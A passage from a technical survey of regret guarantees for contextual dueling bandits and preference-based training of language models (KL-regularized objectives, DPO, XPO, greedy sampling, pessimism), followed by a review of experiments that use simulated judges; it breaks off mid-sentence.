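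The rate $\sqrt{dT}$ seems to conflict with the lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for linear rewards when the arms fill the unit ball. Either the special classes exclude that problem, or the rate leaves out the oracle's error, which would typically grow with $d$. The second explanation fits the result for $K$ arms. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits* gives a bound of order $K\sqrt T$ that depends explicitly on the oracle's performance. MinMaxDB's bound grows only like $\sqrt K$, but the algorithm needs an online routine. The factors $K$ and $\sqrt K$ are 5 and about 2.2 with five arms, and 1,000 and about 32 with 1,000 arms.

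### When the arms are texts

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. If each response is an arm, $\sqrt K$ is about $10^{235}$, so any bound with a factor of $\sqrt K$ or $K$ is useless.

The factor arises because a regression routine only controls the average error on the pairs that the learner shows. If the learner shows an arm with probability 0.001, the squared error on that arm can be 1,000 times the average without violating the guarantee. The learner therefore has to keep showing every arm. Linear proofs avoid the factor by relying on features that the arms share, and their bounds contain at most $\sqrt{\log K}$, which is about 33 when the arms are $10^{470}$ texts.

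The bounds are usable if the arms are only a few candidates sampled from a language model, but regret is then measured against the best of those candidates. To have a 99% chance that at least one candidate is among the best 1% of the model's responses, the learner needs 459 samples. For the best millionth, it needs 4.6 million. Choosing $K$ therefore partly sets the benchmark, and a stricter benchmark requires a larger $K$, which weakens the regret bound.

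The learner also has to search the arms, and it cannot list them all. *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* instead assumes a sampling oracle, a procedure that draws arms without listing them. A language model is one such procedure, but the paper's results are for directly observed rewards rather than pairwise comparisons.

### What a developer can check

Developers can measure some of these conditions, but others depend on the true rewards, which nobody observes. To test whether a reward model stays close to linear, developers can compare its outputs after fine-tuning with the predictions of its linear approximation at the starting weights. They can also compute the effective dimension on past prompts, at least for last-layer features, and repeat the calculation on larger samples to see how fast it grows.

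| Condition | Result that needs it | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Width of order $T^6$ or more | Verma and colleagues; NVLDB | Real models fail it, even for 100 comparisons |
| Output nearly linear in the weight changes | Verma and colleagues | Directly measurable after fine-tuning |
| $\lambda_0>0$ (no duplicate feature vectors) | Verma and colleagues; NVLDB | Measurable; a repeated prompt with the same answer violates it |
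| $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ | Verma and colleagues | Measurable for past prompts, but future ones may differ |
| $B$ or $E$ stays bounded | Verma and colleagues; NVLDB | Not measurable, because it depends on the true rewards |
| $\kappa$ is moderate | Verma and colleagues; NVLDB | Repeated labels reveal near-unanimous pairs, but not how large their gaps are |
| The class contains the true function | AURORA | Poor predictions on new pairs can refute it, but good ones can't prove it |
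| $\Upsilon$ is small for every sequence | AURORA | Finding a function with a much lower total loss can refute it; no finite test can prove it |
| Contexts come independently from one distribution | *Bypassing the Monster* | Tests can detect drift but can't rule it out |
| A minimum gap $\Delta$ | AURORA's savings in labels | Repeated labels can reveal near-ties, but can't prove a gap for unseen prompts |

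## Proofs for preference training of language models

In the problems covered so far, a learner that knew the latent rewards would offer the best arm every time. RLHF has a different goal, because its last stage subtracts a penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. With this penalty, the best policy chooses its responses at random, small errors in the estimated reward add very little regret, and regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$.

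### The KL-regularized objective

Let $\pi(a\mid c)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $a$ to prompt $c$. The reference model $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is usually the language model as it was before preference training. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[r(c,a)\big]-\tau\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\big],$$

where the responses come from $\pi$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ over the responses that $\pi$ gives. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Many papers use $\eta$ for $1/\tau$, and the bounds below convert their results.

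Writing both terms as one logarithm gives

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid c)\,e^{r(c,a)/\tau}}{\pi(a\mid c)}\Big]=\tau\,\mathbb E[\log Z(c)]-\tau\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big],$$

$$\pi^*(a\mid c)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid c)\,e^{r(c,a)/\tau}}{Z(c)},$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly $\tau\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)]$.

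The optimal policy thus reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.5, an extra reward of 1 makes a response 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

Solving the formula for the reward gives $r=\tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\rm ref})+\tau\log Z(c)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in a duel. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, uses this cancellation to fit the language model directly to the labels, without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$.

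### Why small errors cost so little

Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the reference model gives each response with probability one half. The optimal policy gives the better response with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$. If the learner estimates the reward gap as 1.1, its policy gives the better response with probability 0.750, and the loss is 0.00095. Doubling the error to 0.2 raises the loss to 0.0037, about four times as much.

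In general, let $e=\hat r-r$ be the error in the estimated reward and $\hat\pi$ the optimal policy for $\hat r$. The loss for one prompt is

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[e]+\tau\log\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{-e/\tau}\big]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(e)}{2\tau},$$

where the approximation holds for small errors. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself. If two responses differ by 0.09 and the estimated gap is off by 0.1, the learner can pick the wrong one and lose 0.09.

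Estimation errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt t$. Over $T$ rounds, losses proportional to the error then add up to order $\sqrt T$, while losses proportional to its square add up to order $\log T$. If people compare the two responses in the example once per round, the estimated gap has a variance of about $1/(0.197t)$ after $t$ labels, so the expected loss is about $1/(2t)$. The cumulative regret is then about 4.6 after 10,000 rounds and 6.9 after a million.

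The same holds with many features. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of squared uncertainties directly, so the proof doesn't need the Cauchy–Schwarz step that introduced $\sqrt T$ for linear rewards.

In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhao, Ye and colleagues used this to prove logarithmic regret for contextual bandits and multi-step problems. Their algorithms are optimistic, and the bandit version adds a margin of error to each estimated reward before applying the formula for $\pi^*$. The learner in their setting observes rewards directly.

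### Why the $\sqrt T$ lower bounds still hold

The two rates are for regret against different benchmarks. In the example, the regularized optimum gives the worse response 27% of the time. A policy that matches it has no regularized regret, but its regret against always giving the better response is 0.27 per round, or about 269,000 over a million rounds. Always giving the better response would score 0.31 on the regularized objective, while the optimum scores 0.62.

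A lower temperature brings the benchmarks closer together. If the reference model gives the best response with probability $p$, then

$$\text{ordinary regret per round}\le\tau\log\frac1p+\text{regularized regret per round}.$$

This holds because the policy that always gives the best response incurs a penalty of $\tau\log(1/p)$, and the regularized optimum scores at least as well on the regularized objective. With $K$ arms and a uniform reference, $\log(1/p)=\log K$. The regularized regret is of order $K/\tau$ up to logarithms, so ordinary regret is at most about $\tau T\log K+K/\tau$. The best $\tau$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, which makes the total again of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

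For language models, the first term can be large. If the best response has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each of them a probability of one half, $\log(1/p)$ is 69. Even a temperature of 0.01 then allows an ordinary regret of 0.69 per round. The actual regret could be much lower, because many other responses may be nearly as good.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the temperature $\tau$ at which the regret rate changes for $K$ fixed arms with directly observed rewards between 0 and 1. If $\tau$ is at least $\sqrt{K/T}$, an optimistic algorithm has regret of order $K\log^2T/\tau$. Below that temperature, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. The paper's lower bounds match these rates up to logarithmic factors. With five arms and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.022. Because the threshold falls as $T$ grows,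 any fixed temperature eventually gives logarithmic regret.

Their analysis also shows why a strong penalty makes the usual hard problem easy. In that problem the arms differ by about $\Delta=\sqrt{K/T}$, which is too little for the learner to tell them apart in $T$ rounds. Confusing two arms adds about $\Delta$ to the regret per round without a penalty, but about $\Delta^2/(\tau K)$ with a strong one. For five arms, 10,000 rounds and a temperature of $\tau=1$, the penalty reduces this from 0.022 to 0.0001.

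Zhao and colleagues suggest that logarithmic regret fits the sample efficiency that developers observe in KL-regularized training. The theorem supports this only weakly if efficiency means a fast increase in reward, because it bounds regularized regret instead. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may not have the best possible ordinary regret.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

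The quadratic loss helps only if the learner's errors are small on the responses that matter. A learner with a fixed set of comparisons cannot test a response that it overrates. Suppose nobody compared answers that contain poetry, and the fitted reward for them is far too high. A policy that maximizes this reward without a penalty would write poetry for every prompt.

The standard remedy is pessimism, which subtracts the margin of error that the optimistic rule adds. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that applying pessimism to a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood guarantees a policy with a small shortfall, according to *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

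The argument is short for linear rewards. Let $v(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of a policy's responses minus that of the reference model's responses. The estimate of the policy's reward advantage over the reference is off by at most $\beta\lVert v(\pi)\rVert_{V^{-1}}$, where $V$ is the information matrix of the dataset. The learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta^\top v(\pi)-\beta\lVert v(\pi)\rVert_{V^{-1}}.$$

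The true advantage of $\hat\pi$ is at least this lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of any competitor $\pi$. The competitor's lower bound is in turn at most $2\beta\lVert v(\pi)\rVert_{V^{-1}}$ below its true advantage. The learned policy therefore falls short of the competitor by at most

$$2\beta\lVert v(\pi)\rVert_{V^{-1}} .$$

This bound involves only the uncertainty about the competitor policy. The data must therefore cover a good policy but can leave out bad ones, a requirement known as single-policy coverage.

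Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons are between responses that differ by one unit of length, and the other 100 are between responses that differ by one unit of accuracy. The shortfall is at most $0.02\beta$ if the best policy differs from the reference by one unit of length, and at most $0.2\beta$ if it differs by one unit of accuracy. If none of the comparisons were between responses that differ in accuracy, the bound would be useless in the second case, no matter how many comparisons about length were added.

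### Collecting comparisons in rounds

A learner can fill such gaps by choosing new comparisons. In 2023 work on iterative preference learning, Xiong and colleagues gave the first such guarantee for the KL-regularized objective. Their learner draws one response from the best policy under the current estimates and the other from a separate policy chosen to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. According to Ji and colleagues' summary, when rewards are linear in $d$ features, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, or about 100 million for 1,000 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

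In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that choosing the second policy is an intractable optimization problem for a language model. They point out that experiments in this line of work often use heuristic variants, which the theorems don't cover.

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, replaces the second policy with an extra term in the DPO loss. The term favours reward functions whose optimal policies have a high regularized value, which is $\tau\log Z(c)$ for each prompt. By the DPO formula, for any response $b$,

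$$\tau\log Z(c)=r(c,b)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(b\mid c)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(b\mid c)} .$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the duel probabilities, so we can set the reference model's average reward to zero. Averaging over the reference model's responses then shows that the optimal regularized value is $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi)$. Optimism therefore rewards the policy for making the reference model's typical responses less likely. The regularized objective pulls the policy toward the reference, while the exploration bonus pushes it away until we learn from labels which new responses are good.

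Developers can compute this loss with ordinary language-model tools. XPO's theorem gives a sample size of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The theorem also applies to the policy that exactly optimizes the loss, whereas training stops after a limited number of gradient steps.

### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the learner does not need an exploration bonus. In each round, the learner fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and computes the optimal policy for that function. It draws one response from this policy and the other from the reference model.

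This works because the penalty already forces the learner to explore. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy of the form $\pi^*$ gives each response at least $e^{-1/\tau}$ times its reference probability. At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, that factor is 37%, so the learner keeps trying every response the reference model would give. At $\tau = 0.1$, the factor is only 0.005%.

The exact loss formula shows what optimism would add. If no reward is underestimated, $e$ is never negative, and the inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ for $x\ge0$ gives

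$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[e^2]}{2\tau}.$$

Only errors on responses that the policy gives often can then cause a large loss, and the learner gets many labels on those responses. Underestimates are more dangerous. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses. The learner knows that the first has a reward of 0.5 but estimates the second's reward as 0 when it is really 1. Its policy gives the second response about once in 150 tries. The formula above would give a loss of 0.03, but the actual loss is 0.49. A greedy learner eventually corrects this error, but may take a long time.

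The regret bound of Wu and colleagues is of order

$$e^{1/\tau}\,\dim\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions in the class and $\dim$ is a version of its eluder dimension. They compare its growth in $T$ with the logarithmic regret of optimistic methods and leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Ji and colleagues quote the factor as $e^{2/\tau}/\tau$, which is 7.4 at a temperature of 1 but nearly five billion at 0.1. The theorem is therefore mainly useful if the temperature is comparable to the range of the rewards.

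The eluder dimension may be unnecessary here. All the learner's policies stay within a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ of the reference model, so a function that predicts past duels well must also be accurate on the reference model's responses, and hence on those of any later policy. After $t$ labels, the average squared error is of order $e^{1/\tau}\log N/t$, so the total again grows as $\log T$. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) avoids the eluder dimension in its analysis, assuming that the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

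Pessimism also becomes optional with a fixed dataset. For the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the regularized optimum if the number of comparisons is at least

$$n\ge\frac{6\,e^{2/\tau+1}\,C\,\log(N/\delta)}{\tau\,\varepsilon}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of the reference model's probability of producing a pair of responses to the pair's probability in the data. If the reference model generated both responses, $C=1$. If the data came from another model that is half as likely as the reference model to choose each token of some 100-token response, $C$ is at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

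With $C=1$, $\log(N/\delta)=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula requires 120,000 comparisons at a temperature of 1 and 79 trillion at 0.1. For the seven-billion-weight network considered earlier, $\log N$ is about 78 billion, so the formula requires 94 trillion comparisons even at a temperature of 1.

The greedy policy is also the one DPO would produce if it exactly minimized its loss over policies that correspond to rewards between 0 and 1. Actual DPO training stops before reaching that minimum and usually doesn't keep rewards in that range, so the theorem applies to an idealized form of DPO.

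*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a stronger bound for greedy online RLHF, in which cumulative regret never exceeds a constant. A central lemma shows that, under the paper's conditions, the regret of a round is either zero or at least some fixed positive amount. This threshold is similar to the minimum gap that made regret stop growing in the linear case. The regularized loss in the two-response example has no such threshold, since any error in the estimated gap increases the loss. The constant bound must therefore rely on conditions or a measure of regret that rule out these small losses.

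### Large rewards and a moving opponent

The constant $\kappa$ is about $e^W$, where $W=2B$ is the width of the reward range. It enters the bounds for XPO and related methods because nearly certain comparisons give little information about reward gaps. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a weakness in the algorithms, not just in the proofs. If the second response always comes from the reference model, an improved policy soon wins nearly every duel, and the labels no longer show how to improve it further. Greedy sampling also draws its second response from the reference model, but its theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no duel is nearly certain.

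Chen and colleagues first measure regret in win probabilities against a fixed opponent, which they call the sampler. A response's preference-based regret is the probability that the best response would beat the sampler's response, minus the probability that the given response would.

Suppose the best response has reward 10, the learner's has 5 and the sampler's has 0. The best response beats the sampler's 99.995% of the time and the learner's beats it 99.3% of the time, so the preference-based regret is only 0.007, although the learner's reward is 5 below the best. With a stronger sampler whose response also has reward 5, the win rates would be 99.3% and 50%, and the same shortfall in reward would give a preference-based regret of 0.49.

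Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore works in about $W$ stages. During each stage the sampler stays fixed, and the learner adds an exploration bonus for policies that might beat it more often. After $T$ rounds, the preference-based regret is of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log N}+\tau T\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm best}\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\big],$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\pi_{\rm best}$ maximizes reward without a penalty. The resulting policy becomes the sampler for the next stage. If the sampler is far below the best response, the new policy must win clearly more than half its duels against it, so its reward is higher by at least a constant. After enough stages, hardly any response is better than the sampler's by more than 1. A lemma then shows that the shortfall in reward is at most $20W$ times the shortfall in win probability.

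The final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward after a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{d\,W^7\log N}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang and colleagues describe this method as replacing reward-based regret with preference-based regret. That is accurate for each stage, but the final theorem bounds the shortfall in latent reward. The theorem sets the temperature below order $1/\sqrt T$ to make the penalty term negligible, so the rate is $1/\varepsilon^2$ rather than the faster $1/\varepsilon$.

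The new bound grows like $W^7$, which is smaller than an exponential only when $W$ is large enough. At $W=10$, $W^7$ is ten million and $e^W$ is about 22,000. If earlier bounds grow like $e^W$, the new bound is better only when $W$ exceeds about 21. If they grow like $e^{2W}$, as they would if regret is proportional to $\kappa$, the threshold is about 7. The theorem also assumes that win probabilities, rather than rewards, are linear in $d$ features of each pair. Because the logistic function is curved, this assumption may require many more features than a linear reward would.

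The full training loss requires the model to generate new responses while it computes gradients, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They dropped the part of the bonus that depends on these responses and proved that this changes the bonus by at most $\tau/2$ times a KL divergence. The guarantee therefore extends to the simplified loss they used. But the guarantee assumes exact optimization after every comparison, while their experiments updated the model in three large batches.

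### Regularized games with cyclic preferences

The fast rate doesn't require a latent reward. If preferences can be cyclic, the target is a regularized von Neumann winner. Two policies play against each other, and each is penalized for moving away from the reference model. At equilibrium, the two policies are identical and reweight the reference model by $e^{q/\tau}$, where $q$ is a response's probability of beating the equilibrium policy. Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for greedy sampling in this game too, again with a factor exponential in $1/\tau$.

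Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove this factor by assuming more about the features. In their model,

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\big(\phi(c,a)^\top\Theta\,\phi(c,b)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix with $\Theta^\top=-\Theta$, so that swapping the two responses reverses the sign. Two features are enough for a cycle. Take $\Theta$ with 1 and −1 off the diagonal, and three feature vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each response then beats the next with probability 0.70. The model also includes linear latent rewards if one feature is the same for every response.

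Their main theorem shows that, for any strongly convex penalty, the policy that is optimal for an estimated $\Theta$ has a loss at most proportional to the squared estimation error. A strongly convex penalty curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic. The KL divergence does this, and so do several alternatives that researchers have proposed to prevent models from exploiting flaws in the reward. The fast rate therefore comes from the curvature and not from the exponential formula for $\pi^*$.

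The proof bounds the loss $X$ by an expression that itself contains $X$. To first order, an error in $\Theta$ affects $X$ only to the extent that the learner's policy differs from its opponent's best reply, because a policy always ties with itself. Strong convexity limits this difference to order $\sqrt{X/\tau}$. With an estimation error of size $E$, $X$ is therefore at most of order $E\sqrt{X/\tau}+E^2$, and solving for $X$ gives a bound of order $E^2(1+1/\tau)$.

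For greedy sampling with the logistic link function, cumulative regret is of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\tau\,C_{\min}},\ \frac{d^2\sqrt T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\Big\},$$

leaving out $\kappa$ and a logarithm in the second term. Here $C_{\min}$ measures how well an exploration policy covers the least explored direction of the feature space, and it is never above $1/d$. For 10 features, a temperature of 1 and the best possible coverage, the first expression falls below 1 per round, which is more than a round can ever cost, only after about 30 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

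The learner must know the exploration policy, which supplies the second response in every duel. The regret covers only the first response, so poor responses from the exploration policy don't add to it. The learner also has to compute the exact equilibrium for each estimate of $\Theta$. Lee and colleagues assume a routine for this but don't claim it is efficient.

### Generalization and gradient steps

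All these results treat the last stage of RLHF as a formula to apply or an optimization problem to solve exactly. Li and colleagues instead analyze training on a finite set of $n$ prompts, including the effect of stopping after $S$ gradient steps. They prove that the shortfall on new prompts is at most of order

- $n^{-1/2}$ for the exact optimum on the training prompts,
- $S^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$ for gradient ascent,
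- $S^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$ for stochastic gradient ascent, which estimates each step from a sample.

These rates are slow. Reducing the term with $S$ to 0.1 takes on the order of 10,000 steps of gradient ascent or 100 million stochastic steps.

The proof uses algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt hardly changes how well the policy does on any prompt, the policy's average score on the training prompts must be close to its average on new ones. Stability holds under a coverage assumption, which requires the training prompts to span more and more of the feature space as $n$ grows.

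The setting differs from RLHF in an important way because the learner knows the true rewards. It involves no comparisons or reward model, so the bounds leave out the errors that the rest of the theory is about. The policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{\theta^\top\phi}$ for fixed features, which excludes fine-tuning the network's hidden layers. Li and colleagues also assume that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, so each prompt can have at most $d$ responses.

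Known linear rewards also make an exact solution possible, because the same $\theta$ is optimal for every prompt and a sufficiently varied set of prompts identifies it. For a 10-dimensional feature vector with norm at most 1, the theorem's condition requires at least 1.5 million prompts.

The table leaves out logarithmic factors other than those in $T$ and $N$.

| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Relation to actual training |
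|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism (Zhu and colleagues) | Fixed data that cover a good policy; linear rewards | Shortfall of order $1/\sqrt n$ | Idealized: needs a margin of error for every policy |
| Iterative learning (Xiong and colleagues) | Linear rewards | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | Idealized: intractable choice of the second response |
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Realizability; bounded rewards | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$, exponential in $W$ | Usable loss, but exact optimization |
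| Optimistic learning (Zhao and colleagues) | Directly observed rewards | Regret of order $\log T$ | Idealized: optimism over a whole function class |
| Wu and colleagues | Realizability; rewards between 0 and 1 | $e^{1/\tau}\dim\log(NT)$ | Simple sampling, but an exact fit and policy after every label |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear win probabilities; Bradley–Terry model | $dW^7\log N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | Covers the simplified loss, but not batches or gradient steps |
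| Lee and colleagues | Bilinear preferences; known exploration policy | $d^4(\log T)^2/(\tau C_{\min})$ | Idealized: exact equilibrium after every label |
| Li and colleagues | Known linear rewards; fixed features | $S^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$ or $S^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$ | Covers gradient steps, but not learning from preferences |

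## Experiments with simulated judges

In most experiments on dueling bandits, a program compares the two arms in place of a person. It looks up each arm's reward and draws a label with the Bradley–Terry probability for the difference in reward. The rewards come from a formula in synthetic tests, and usually from a large reward model trained on human choices in tests with language models.

A judge simulated from a preference model follows that model by construction, so these experiments test how well a learner explores and estimates rewards, not whether people choose as the model assumes. The experimenters know every reward, so they can compute regret exactly, which nobody can do with human judges. They can also repeat a run with fresh labels as often as they like.

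### Synthetic rewards

In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared GINOP with eight published algorithms over 2,000 rounds, with 30 arms and 20 independent trials. GINOP had lower cumulative regret than seven of them: MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB for linear rewards, two algorithms for kernel rewards (which vary smoothly between similar arms), and the two neural algorithms of Verma and colleagues. The eighth, a kernel algorithm called MR-LPF that works in phases, did about as well as GINOP. The paper shows the margins only as plotted curves, not as numbers.

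Ben Yahmed and colleagues say the baselines' regret curves don't visibly flatten within 2,000 rounds because their $\sqrt T$ shape appears only in much longer runs. They don't estimate how fast GINOP's regret grows, so the experiment is evidence that GINOP incurs less regret early on, but it doesn't confirm the rate in the theorem.

They attribute GINOP's advantage to its weaker dependence on the curvature constant $\kappa$. The three test problems support this to different degrees. In the neural test, the reward is a cosine, so rewards differ by at most 2 and $\kappa$ is at most 9.5. In the linear test with 10 features, the arms are random vectors of length 1 and $\theta$ has length at most 2. By a rough calculation, the rewards of the best and worst arms differ by at most about 2.6 in a typical trial, which makes $\kappa$ about 15.

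Only the kernel test has severe saturation. Its reward is the Ackley function, a bumpy curve often used to test optimization methods. Unless the code rescales it, the best and worst arms differ by about 12.5, and the worst arm beats the best in about one duel in 260,000. This is also the test in which MR-LPF, whose regret bound avoids the dependence on $\kappa$, kept up with GINOP, as expected if the explanation is right.

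The algorithms' settings may account for part of the difference. Ben Yahmed and colleagues followed the original recommendations for CoLSTIM, which meant a warm-up of 300 of the 2,000 rounds with 10 features and 600 with 20. GINOP presumably ran with a smaller margin of error than its theorem requires. With the theorem's margin, by the end of the linear test the learner would still keep at least every function whose total log loss is within 5,200 of the best fit, or 2.6 per duel. Treating every duel as a coin flip gives a log loss of only 0.69 per duel, so after 2,000 rounds the learner couldn't even rule out that all arms are equal.

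The description of the neural test omits the class of functions GINOP searches. If that class contained only cosines of weighted sums, GINOP would have only 10 weights to estimate, while its competitors had to train a whole network.

Verma and colleagues tested their algorithms on two reward functions, $10(x^\top\theta)^2$ and $\cos(3x^\top\theta)$, with five arms and five features. Over 20 repetitions, both neural algorithms had lower average and weak regret than three linear baselines, whose regret grew linearly. They tuned the exploration constant for two of the linear baselines and used the same value for their own algorithms, which if anything favours the baselines.

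The choice of reward functions favours the networks much more. Both functions give $x$ and $-x$ the same reward, and the features are symmetric around zero, so the best linear fit is flat. A linear learner can do little better than choosing at random. The result shows that a small network can learn these rewards from duels, but not that it would beat a linear model when the reward is only mildly curved.

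The squared reward also violates the theorem's assumption that rewards lie between −1 and 1. It averages about 5.6 and can in principle reach 250. Verma and colleagues also retrained the network only every 20 rounds, with 50 gradient steps each time. Regret rose as they increased the number of arms or features from 5 to 25, which is consistent with the bound's dependence on the effective dimension.

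### Choosing pairs for a fixed language model

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested active selection on responses from Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google. For each prompt, the model generates 100 candidate responses and the learner picks two for the judge to compare. The learner updates a reward model after every 32 labels, while the language model stays fixed. For evaluation, the learner chooses the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. Its win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

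They compared four ways of picking the pair:

- Passive exploration, the usual practice in RLHF, takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high estimated reward.
- Infomax takes the two responses whose comparison is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions and takes the best response under each.

The last two need a measure of uncertainty, which comes from an ensemble of ten small networks. All ten take the language model's last-layer output as input and are trained on the same labels, but they start from different weights. Where the labels don't determine the outcome of a comparison, the networks' predictions tend to differ.

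With about 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best method without an uncertainty estimate, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is because it keeps refining its estimates of responses that it has already identified as poor.

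On one prompt, estimating uncertainty helped the double Thompson learner correct a mistake. The judge preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time, but at some points both the double Thompson learner and the Boltzmann learner rated the other response higher. The double Thompson learner's ensemble still included win probabilities above one half for the preferred response, and after 40,000 labels the learner ranked the two responses correctly. The Boltzmann learner didn't correct its error.

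The experiments also tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty was informative. A predicted win probability of 50% can mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is clearly better but the learner hasn't identified which. If the true probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, two independent labels for the same pair agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% if the responses are equally good. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires predicting several labels jointly. The ensemble predicted labels one at a time about as well as a single network did, and it was much better at predicting them jointly.

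The judge was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on a public Anthropic dataset of human choices. Two labels for the same query agreed 62% of the time on average. If all queries were alike, this would correspond to a win probability of about 0.75 and a reward gap of about 1.1. A typical duel was therefore far from saturated, so the experiment provides little evidence about the problems with large $\kappa$.

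All the win-rate curves levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward models, which are small networks on top of a frozen language model. Another possible cause is that the learner trained only on its 3,200 most recent labels. A passive learner with 30,000 labels had discarded most of them, so the tenfold advantage might be smaller for learners that keep all their data.

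### Updating the language model as labels arrive

A learner that only chooses among the responses of a fixed model can't get better responses than that model produces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, treat preference training explicitly as a contextual dueling bandit and update the language model during learning. Their system, SEA, samples candidates from the current model. A randomly drawn member of an ensemble of reward models picks the first response. The second response depends on who provides the labels:

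- For live users, another random draw from the ensemble picks it, so both responses are likely to be good.
- For paid annotators, it is the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain.

SEA then trains the language model on the judge's labels together with labels that the ensemble generates itself.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on a summarization task with three open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At every size, SEA had a higher win rate than both offline training and an online learner that takes random pairs from the current model. This held for DPO and for two similar training losses. With DPO, SEA needed one-fifth to one-half as many labels as that online learner to reach the same win rate.

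The judge in these experiments was a reward model that always chose the response with the higher reward. This makes learning easier than under the Bradley–Terry model, because a single label shows for certain which response is better. When Liu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead, the results varied more.

They also compared the two selection rules with one based only on uncertainty. The rule for live users gave the best responses during learning, and the uncertainty rule gave the worst. The rule for paid annotators produced the best final model, followed by the uncertainty rule and then the rule for live users. These results agree with the theoretical distinction between cumulative regret and simple regret. As a practical reason, Liu and colleagues add that two similarly good responses produce only small gradients in DPO-style training.

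Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, carried out a larger experiment with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts. Their judge was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Bradley–Terry labels. They compared four training methods:

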